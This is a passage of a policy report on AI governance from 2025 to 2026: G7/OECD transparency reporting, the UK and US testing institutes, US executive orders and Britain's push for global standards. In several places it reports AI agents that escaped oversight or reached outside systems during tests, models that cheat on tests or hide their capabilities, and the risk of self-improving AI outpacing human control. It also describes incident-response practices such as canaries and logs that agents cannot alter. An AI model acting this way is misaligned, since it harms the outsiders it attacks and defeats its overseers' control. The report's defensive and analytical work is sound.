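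In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 reports. The reporting organisations ranged from multinational technology firms to a school, and their practices also varied widely. Large firms tended to look at risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on problems in their own sector. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Common protections included secure test environments, filters on training data and staged releases.

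The OECD's summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, found that most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but only a few large firms were trying out watermarks and similar tools. Companies that sell to other businesses often gave safety information only to their customers, under contract. An earlier OECD review, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, found that transparency about training data was inconsistent, especially among these business suppliers. Organisations worked often with governments and universities but less with civil society groups.

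Several participants said the exercise helped them internally because legal, technical and executive staff had to agree on who was responsible for what. This may be the best evidence that the reporting framework changed anything, though it is self-reported and concerns coordination more than safety.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They studied 24 reports, 110 survey replies and a number of interviews. Thirteen organisations reported on company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Some wrote as developers and others as users of someone else's model. Most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. The companies under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones, because they could point to documents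 they had already published.

### Version 2.0

In March 2026 the OECD invited organisations to try a revised framework, and it launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May. The OECD (2026) designed it to be simpler, especially for small companies, and it also covers AI agents. It has separate questions for model developers, companies that build applications, and organisations that only use AI, so that each can concentrate on what is relevant to it. This should also make it easier to compare similar organisations, since the difficulty of doing so was one of the main weaknesses of the first version.

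More than 50 organisations promised to report under version 2.0. The OECD asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for its next analytical review and published 31 on 2 October, including reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere. Four more followed in November. At the end of that month, the OECD's list included only about 20 of the organisations that had promised to report. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those missing.

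Nine of the 25 organisations in the first round had not reported again, although their reports were by then more than a year old. Under the OECD's rules, organisations must report at least every 12 months or they may lose their listing.

Participation seems to depend on which government is promoting the scheme. No French organisation reported in the first round, but in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency, ten of the 35 reports were French, including one from RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Organisations from 11 countries reported across the two rounds. None was from Britain or Italy, both G7 members, although Google's reports may cover its London-based DeepMind unit.

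The broad range of participants helps the OECD learn how ordinary organisations manage AI. It contributes less to the G7's original aim, since a transport operator's report does not show whether a developer of highly capable models tests them properly.

### The Friends Group and its partners

In May 2024 Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group to win support for the principles from governments outside the G7. Kenya, Nigeria, Brunei, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam were among those that joined over the following months, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By March 2026 the group had 66 members. They met in Tokyo in February 2025 and again in March 2026, when they announced an action plan for the year.

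Companies and other organisations can join a Partners' Community, which Japan launched with 16 members at the first Tokyo meeting. A year later it had 38, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the World Bank and the research group SaferAI. Partners help governments put the principles into practice and encourage developers to report.

The Friends Group has more than six times as many members as the Network of testing institutes, partly because it is much easier to join. A government only has to support a set of principles and needs no laboratory or technical staff. The Hiroshima Process is therefore the more international of the two arrangements by membership. But by the end of November 2026, most members had no company that had submitted a report, so the group has spread the G7's principles more widely than the practice of reporting on them.

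### Three presidencies

Italy did the most to develop the reporting framework. During its 2024 G7 presidency, it turned a line in a ministerial declaration into a finished questionnaire in nine months.

Canada's presidency in 2025 focused on getting businesses to adopt AI. According to CAIDP, ministers meeting in Montréal that December recognised the reports' role in building users' trust and asked the OECD to make them easier to understand. The ministers added no duty to report and no check on what companies wrote.

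In May 2026, during France's G7 presidency, the OECD launched version 2.0 on the margins of the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris. The G7 leaders met at Évian from 15 to 17 June, but their texts did not refer to the Hiroshima Process, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, with commitments on AI-generated abuse material and age-appropriate chatbots. Their other discussions of AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

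France also invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders. Only some of these companies had filed reports under the G7's framework, so the invitation evidently did not depend on filing. Bogen and colleagues had suggested in January that governments consider good reports when making procurement, partnership and funding decisions. Tying summit invitations to reports would have been a similar incentive.

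The omission at Évian had no immediate effect on reporting, which the OECD runs with its own staff. It could matter more over several years, because companies report partly to show governments that they are cooperating, and they may stop reporting if leaders no longer seem interested.

### Who checks the reports

The OECD does not check whether the reports are true. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD can ask for supporting information that it will not publish, but it does not use this power to verify answers. Organisations attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge.

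Organisations that commit to the code and complete the form appear on the OECD's website under the "HAIP Brand", with their names and logos. The OECD states that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance, though customers who see the logo may not know that. The OECD can remove an organisation whose conduct does not match its report. Removal is the closest the G7 process comes to a penalty, but the rules do not make anyone responsible for checking whether conduct matches the reports.

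The government testing institutes have no formal role in the G7 code or the OECD's reporting process. The G7 agreed the code on 30 October 2023, a few days before Britain launched its institute and the United States announced one, and did not name any testing body in it. The OECD's later questions about outside expertise do not mention the institutes, and its rules do not provide for sending them reports. The only connection is through the companies, which can choose to mention a government test in their answers, as OpenAI did, without the institute having to confirm it.

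As a result, officials in Paris collect companies' accounts of how they test their models, while officials in London and Washington have seen some of the same models and know how much access they received. No procedure combines the two sets of information.

### Is publication enough?

Self-reporting lets a company choose what to include and describe its plans as if they were established practice. Bogen and colleagues found that most answers were high-level and hard to verify. Companies that do little to follow the code can also choose not to report, so the published reports probably make the industry look better than it is.

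Supporters answer that publishing the reports itself puts pressure on companies. Business at OECD, which represents employers at the OECD, welcomed a common format that makes companies' measures easier to compare in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025). Competitors can copy good practices, and business customers can ask a supplier why its answer is less detailed than a competitor's. Employees who know that a statement is false can object to it. In the United States, the FTC could also bring a deception case over a false safety claim.

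As with the code itself, outsiders can hold a company only to specific statements, and many of the answers are too general for that. Outside scrutiny has also been limited so far. About half of the people who answered Bogen and colleagues' survey had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The researchers read every report and criticised the form and the vagueness of the answers, but they could hardly have exposed a false answer without access to the companies' records.

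Companies have also resisted being compared, although comparison is supposed to make publication effective. Researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed a system for scoring the reports, and the organisations they interviewed objected. The OECD recorded the same objection from participants, who argued that a ranking would penalise honesty. The concern is reasonable, because a company that admits a weakness would score below one that hides it as long as nobody verifies the answers. But this is a better reason to check the reports than to leave them unranked.

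As a modest start, Bogen and colleagues propose that each report show which parts an outsider has audited, who did it, when, and what they found. The testing institutes could help without revealing secrets. If a developer wrote that the UK institute had tested a model before release, the institute could confirm this and say how many days it had. Readers would then have some information about testing that did not depend on the developer's word. The institutes might hesitate, since reporting that they had only three days, for example, could embarrass a company whose next model they hope to test.

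## February 2025 to November 2026: Both institutes turn to security and the American one stops publishing

A testing institute can confirm what a developer tells the OECD only if its government lets it publish. The British and American governments both moved their institutes towards national security in 2025. The British institute kept publishing results and received more money. The American institute signed agreements with three more developers, then stopped publishing its evaluations.

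### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (UK government, 2025) lists the institute's priorities as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on subjects such as how to stop people from making child abuse images with AI.

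The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with these issues, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems.

Ministers played down the change. Kyle (2025) said in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, that the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is only partly true. The institute's founding paper included bias and manipulation among the subjects of its early tests, although its first published results, in May 2024, did not cover bias.

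The institute also continued to cover risks from the models themselves, which the word "security" might seem to exclude. Kyle told Parliament that such risks might exist alongside those from misuse, and that the institute would be critical to understanding them. He also instructed it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed, which helps explain its later work on Chinese models.

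Some observers saw a larger retreat. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* linked the new name to Britain's refusal that week to sign a pact on open, inclusive and ethical AI at the Paris summit. The article concluded that the institute would turn from the risks of AI to cybersecurity and crime. Kyle's statement contradicts this, as do the institute's later studies of models that cheat in tests or hide what they can do.

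The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, raised a different concern in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. It saw the UK institute's partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory as a sign that the government wanted to use advanced AI for defence, despite the models' security weaknesses. Kyle's letter described a much narrower role for the laboratory, which was to help assess models' scientific abilities.

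The announcement also included an agreement that created another possible conflict of interest. Britain's Sovereign AI unit signed it with Anthropic the same day, to explore uses of AI in public services and scientific research. The government was therefore seeking Anthropic's help with economic growth while its institute tested Anthropic's models. The unit was separate from the institute, which reduces the conflict but does not remove it, since ministers were responsible for both.

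### The British budget of autumn 2026

The government gave the institute another £120 million in its autumn 2026 budget, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. The trade association, which had lobbied for more funding for the institute, counted this as part of a package of more than £415 million for AI security. The rest went to a biosecurity initiative (£165 million), a centre for finding software vulnerabilities (£70 million) and the first phase of a national cyber defence scheme (£60 million).

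techUK did not specify how many years the £120 million would cover. Spent in a single year, it would be more than twice the annual budget of about £50 million that CSIS reported in 2024, but spread over four years it would add £30 million a year.

OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide the biosecurity initiative with up to £200 million in model access and credits, more than the government is contributing. Researchers there may find it harder to criticise two companies that supply so much of what they work with. The institute's new funding comes from taxpayers, but public money could not guarantee it access to models, and Britain temporarily lost its early access that autumn.

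The institute's place in government has become less clear. It began in the science department, but by mid-2026 the UK government's web page *AI Security Institute* listed it as part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. The page describes its mission broadly, as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and developing ways to reduce them.

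### The American institute gets new tasks

When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, the US institute lost the policy behind its work but stayed within NIST. On 3 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's guidance was voluntary, so it had never had the power to limit them.

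The statement gave the centre the following tasks:

- develop security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
- assess the abilities of American and adversaries' AI systems, the spread of foreign AI and the state of international competition;
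- look for vulnerabilities, hidden back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- develop test methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

The first two tasks largely continued the institute's earlier work. The restriction to "demonstrable" risks could have excluded loss of control over AI systems, which was hard to demonstrate in 2025, before the incidents of 2026 made doing so much easier.

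The last task matters most for international governance. The centre took part in a Network meant to agree on how to test models. Every member has national interests, but the American centre had written instructions from its government to resist foreign regulation of American companies, and one of its partners, the European Commission, regulates those companies. When American experts object to a European test method, their colleagues may reasonably wonder whether the reason is scientific or commercial.

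Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission with bipartisan support. Carvao was right about the stated purpose, but the centre continued to test models.

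### Agreements with five developers

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the centre evaluate their models before and after release. The centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Meta and Amazon were not among the five companies.

NIST did not explain in its announcement what had changed in the older agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic had gained or lost any say over the publication of results. It also did not specify how long before release the centre would receive a model.

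The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Experts from other parts of the government could take part, and they regularly gave feedback through a task force on AI and national security that the centre convened. Security agencies could therefore examine commercial models through the US institute even before the president gave them a larger role of their own.

That was already under discussion. The Axios article *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering an executive order on cybersecurity and some form of government clearance for new models. This was a sharp change for an administration that had promised to remove obstacles to AI.

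### The order of 2 June 2026

The change followed a series of models with strong hacking skills. In April Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, and OpenAI had done the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Across about 50 partners, Mythos Preview flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown software flaws, according to R&D World (2026). An attacker with the same ability could do a great deal of damage before anyone fixed the flaws.

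The White House prepared an executive order in late May and invited AI executives to the signing, but postponed it at short notice. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

The order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), put three bodies in charge of a new testing scheme: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Department of War, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security. They had 60 days to design it and had to consult White House officials and the head of NIST. It was to work as follows:

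1. The government develops a classified test of models' cyber abilities.
2. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
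4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure before others get the model.

The period lasts at most 30 days and ends when the developer gives the model to its first outside partners, which may be well before the public gets it. News reports often described it, less accurately, as a 30-day review before public release. A developer could offer three days, or none, without breaking any rule. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new AI models.

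An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) quotes Sean Cooksey, a managing director of the lobbying firm and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, who called the reduction a "minor win" for the technology industry. He noted that the government would still decide which models counted. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's major releases at 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. A 90-day review would have lasted longer than the 2026 gap, and a 30-day review takes up about three-fifths of it.

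Thirty days would be long enough to run many existing tests, but building a new cyber simulation can take months, so a government has to have its tests ready before it receives the model.

The new scheme overlapped with the centre's agreements but differed from them in several ways.

| | The centre's agreements, May 2026 | The order's scheme, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA's director decides which models are covered |
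| Risks examined | National security risks, including cyber, biological and chemical ones | Cyber abilities |
| Timing | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Company's duty | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Test methods | Both unclassified and classified settings | Classified |

The June scheme would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping with a biological weapon, so the centre's agreements were still needed. But the order did not name the centre, and only its parent agency, NIST, had a consulting role.

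### The halt to published evaluations

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the report, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. Some people in the administration also thought that Trump had given a new group work the centre was already doing.

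A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the newspaper that carrying out the president's AI policy was a "whole-of-government effort". She neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

The evidence that publication stopped is stronger than the evidence about who ordered it. In November the Associated Press reported as fact that the centre had stopped publishing, and that members of Congress had begun in August to ask why. But the centre's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 appeared in July, after the reported instruction, so the pause may at first have applied only to some models or taken effect gradually.

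Some secrecy is defensible. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help an attacker choose which model to use, and publishing a classified test would let developers train their models to pass it. But neither risk requires withholding every result. The British institute published its findings on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 without releasing the solutions to its tests.

The public and other governments, including those in the Network, lost their only regular independent American government source on what these models could do. In early June even OpenAI called for the centre to be strengthened, and by August it had asked for more money and support for the centre.

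### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another order, telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It applies to official communications and to documents whose wording isn't set by statute, according to ExecutiveGov. Agencies also had 60 days to propose a federal definition.

The administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, whereas AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far better than people at almost every intellectual task. By 16 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but it still tested the same kinds of commercial models. NIST's general introduction to its AI work, a web page from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. Staff updated the page the day after the order.

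### The White House accord

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the naming order. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The two-page text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reported. The accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

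Each company promised four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that staff fix any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
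- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three and sees that the company acts on them.

The second and fourth layers are more specific than anything in the G7 code, since an outsider can find out whether a company has set up a board committee. The accord is weaker on publication, because it sends the auditors' reports to the company's own board, whereas the G7 code asks for a public transparency report on each major new model. None of the four layers involves the government.

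Companies also choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common test method, so two companies could pass audits that measured different things. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might narrow the differences. But meetings between rivals raise the competition questions that had led Amodei to ask for a waiver earlier that month, which a voluntary accord cannot grant.

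The accord creates no legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length, including the signatories' acceptance that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". By early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether companies kept their promises.

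### Practices for incidents during training and testing

On 16 October the centre, CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. The practices cover preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding, recovering and reporting.

The practices are for what the agencies call an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that break its operator's rules or escape human oversight. According to the National Law Review, the AI system is the source of the harm in a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cyberattack the computer system is the target.

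If testers tell an agent to break into a practice computer, and it finds a way onto the internet and attacks a real company, that is a control incident. If an agent obeys an instruction that a criminal has hidden on a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident. The company whose systems the agent damaged may see little difference, but testers need to find out why the agent went beyond its task in the first case and protect it from hostile instructions in the second.

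The most useful advice is that operators should limit agents' access to the internet, prevent them from altering the logs of their actions, and expect them to find mistakes in the set-up. Operators should also place decoys called "canaries" outside the area where an agent is supposed to work, to raise an alarm if the agent touches them. After an incident, they should replay what the agent did to confirm that the new controls would have stopped it, and restart only after checking that the shutdown mechanisms work.

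Under the reporting practices, developers should tell anyone whose systems an agent compromised and obey existing laws on reporting cyberattacks. They should then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also recommend informing the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. The practices name the centre as a recipient of incident reports, whereas the G7 code named none, but the centre still cannot require developers to report.

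A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argued in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the agencies wrote the document for AI laboratories and neglected the organisations that the laboratories' agents attack. In the four months to October, four developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents, about half of which affected outsiders. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach. The criticism is too broad, because the agencies do ask developers to notify victims. But the document gives victims little help in protecting themselves, and Mitiga has a commercial interest in pointing this out.

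The practices are voluntary but may gain some legal weight. The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which could matter if a victim sues. A court could ask whether the developer kept logs that the agent could not alter, which is a much easier question to answer than whether its measures were "appropriate" under the G7 code.

According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its main guide to responding to computer incidents and may add a part on AI systems that cause harm through misuse, malfunction or unintended behaviour. The US institute could therefore still publish guidance on how others should test models, even though it no longer publishes its own test results.

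### Who runs the centre

The centre was short of money and had no permanent director. In April 2026 it hired a director who left within days. Axios identified him as Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, and said he had reportedly left under pressure after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements but resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director.

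Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) that the centre's annual budget was $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Congress had made up to $10 million available for 2024, when the American institute had agreements with two developers instead of five.

Burke also reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Her sources were two former government officials who knew about the discussions and feared reprisals against current staff. Burke did not name the office, and the White House did not answer her specific questions about the centre. The account is credible, but no published document confirms it, and informal reporting could range from a weekly telephone call to approval of test results.

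The White House pointed instead to its new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that it answers to the president and his chief of staff. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair; Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of them is from Commerce, the centre's parent department. The FTC was investigating several of the companies whose relations with the government Ferguson would now help coordinate.

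### Less independence, or more influence?

Critics of the reported link fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Burke that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should make policy. The concern is strongest for findings that would contradict Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax". One example would be a finding that a popular American model is dangerous.

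Others told Burke that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible for a small office inside a standards agency, which had lost much of the cyber work to the NSA. Britain's taskforce, which reported to the prime minister as well as the science secretary in 2023, offers some support. It hired quickly and gained access to other parts of the government, though it also had a much larger budget.

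The centre never had a court's independence. The commerce secretary, whom the president appoints and can dismiss, set its tasks in 2025 and could change them. Its protection came mainly from NIST's scientific reputation and from publishing its results, which let outsiders check its methods and notice if findings changed. The reported instruction to stop publishing came from the White House in June, months before the reported new arrangement, so the centre's formal distance from the White House had not protected it even then.

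The evidence so far favours the critics, though not conclusively. By 8 November the closer relationship had not brought the centre a larger budget or a permanent director, and the centre had not resumed publishing its evaluations. But the arrangement was recent, and Congress could still give the centre more money or require it to publish.

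## September to December 2026: Britain loses and regains early access and seeks global standards

As the White House took more interest in model testing, American officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Reporters learned of the request in September 2026, and the White House reversed the decision in October. By then Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, was planning to make AI the main subject of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the European Union.

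### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Early in September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Mythos 5.1, from the UK institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about it in the Commons, and Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Anthropic had made Mythos 5.1 available only to a set of American organisations. In April the company had also limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, but the institute tested that model and published the results.

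On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to wait for an American review. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted American systems to be secure before the companies shared new models with partners. The official called this the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg on 25 September, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic appeared to have complied. When it announced the model, it had written that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. OpenAI declined to comment, so it was unclear whether it had withheld anything.

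The report was awkward for Burnham, who had met President Trump in New York two days before it appeared. In his speech to the UN General Assembly that month, Burnham had offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House was again allowing developers to give Britain early access to their models. Reuters interpreted this as a softer American stance on international safety work (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). On 9 October Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but the practices that American agencies published the following week were still voluntary.

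Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the change in a speech on 12 October. The Telegraph credited his lobbying. Narayan credited a meeting that King Charles had held for technology executives in September, which he said had helped ministers and companies to talk. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. He based this confidence on "the conversations we've had" and did not mention a written agreement.

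### Why goodwill was not enough

Critics of voluntary testing had mainly worried that a company might refuse. Anthropic had let the institute test its models since 2024, and this time the obstacle was the US government. A developer that deals voluntarily with two governments will usually side with the one that can harm it more. The White House had only made a request, but earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, and it could presumably do so again.

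Britain had no agreement it could invoke, because neither its 2024 memorandum with the United States nor the Network's mission statement gave it a right to see models or results.

A British statute would have helped only partly. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a developer that wanted British customers would then have to weigh one government's demand against the other's. But Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it had no British sales to lose. Someone could still have stolen the model and used it against British networks.

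The American argument has some merit, because models like Mythos can find many serious software flaws, and each additional tester creates another place from which a model or its findings could leak. But the UK institute already handles secret material, and British networks run much of the same software as American ones. The restriction gave American defenders more time but left Britain, an ally, less informed about its own weaknesses.

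The interruption lasted about five weeks, from early September to 11 October. Leading developers were by then releasing major models about every seven weeks, so an institute that loses five weeks of access may still be testing one model when its successor arrives.

### The institute's letter of 29 November

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, soon raised a larger problem with access. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the government published on 30 November, is about AI systems that help to build their successors.

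The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains the technical background. AI agents already write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge the results. Better AI can do more of this research, which can in turn produce better AI. Researchers would call this process recursive self-improvement if it no longer needed human intervention.

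The directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". They believed, though "highly uncertain", that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". These passages appear in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

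Inc. Russia (2026), a business magazine, summarised the evidence behind the warning, though its account may also draw on the primer:

- In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February.
- The average OpenAI researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day. At the start of the year the figure was about half a day.
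- In September the estimated cost of those agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, was about twice what the researchers earned, not counting shares.

Most of these figures are the developers' own estimates, and neither company had fully automated its research. A shortage of computing power or new training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. The figures show a rapid change in how two companies work, but they are weaker evidence that the next models will improve at the same speed.

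Partial automation is risky too. If agents write more code than people can check, a company has to check it with other AI systems, and a mistake those systems miss can affect how the company builds its next model.

Developers now use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. The access agreements and the G7's transparency reports mostly centre on a model's release. A model used inside a company for six months could help design its successor, or accidentally attack an outside system, before any government tester has seen it. The G7 code calls for testing during development, but the developer decides when to test and who does it.

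The institute planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering how developers should monitor their most advanced models, what they should disclose about automated research and how they should manage risk.

### Burnham's four guardrails

On 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, made up of House of Commons committee chairs. He quoted the letter and said the world was approaching a "tipping point". A cyberattack had forced some of the work and pensions ministry's services offline the previous week, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he gave no breakdown of these reports.

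In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham called for international agreement on four "guardrails", all of which overlap with the G7 code of conduct.

| Burnham's guardrail | Nearest part of the G7 code | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| People control AI, can tell when it goes wrong and can step in | Look for models that copy themselves or train other models | A general rule of human control |
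| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Transparency reports; sharing information with public authorities "as appropriate" | Speed, and less discretion |
| Independent experts can check that developers manage the risks | Independent outsiders help to test models | A check on the company's methods as well as its model |
| AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Work on health, education and climate; protection of model weights | Very little |

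Burnham wants the G20 to agree these points as a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The institute was to publish details of the proposed standards before the G20's December 2026 meeting in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to developers, and set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

The G20 has a clear advantage over the G7 because China is a member. But its leaders work by consensus and their declarations create no legal duties, so the compact would probably have the same legal weight as the Hiroshima principles. It also needs Trump's agreement, or at least his silence, and in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the government wants to use its presidency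 to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing". The coalition could go ahead without Washington, but it would then lack the country where most of the leading developers are based.

Burnham accepted that governments might have to act before the 2027 summit. At the pace of late 2026, developers would release about seven more generations of models by then.

### No bill for the institute

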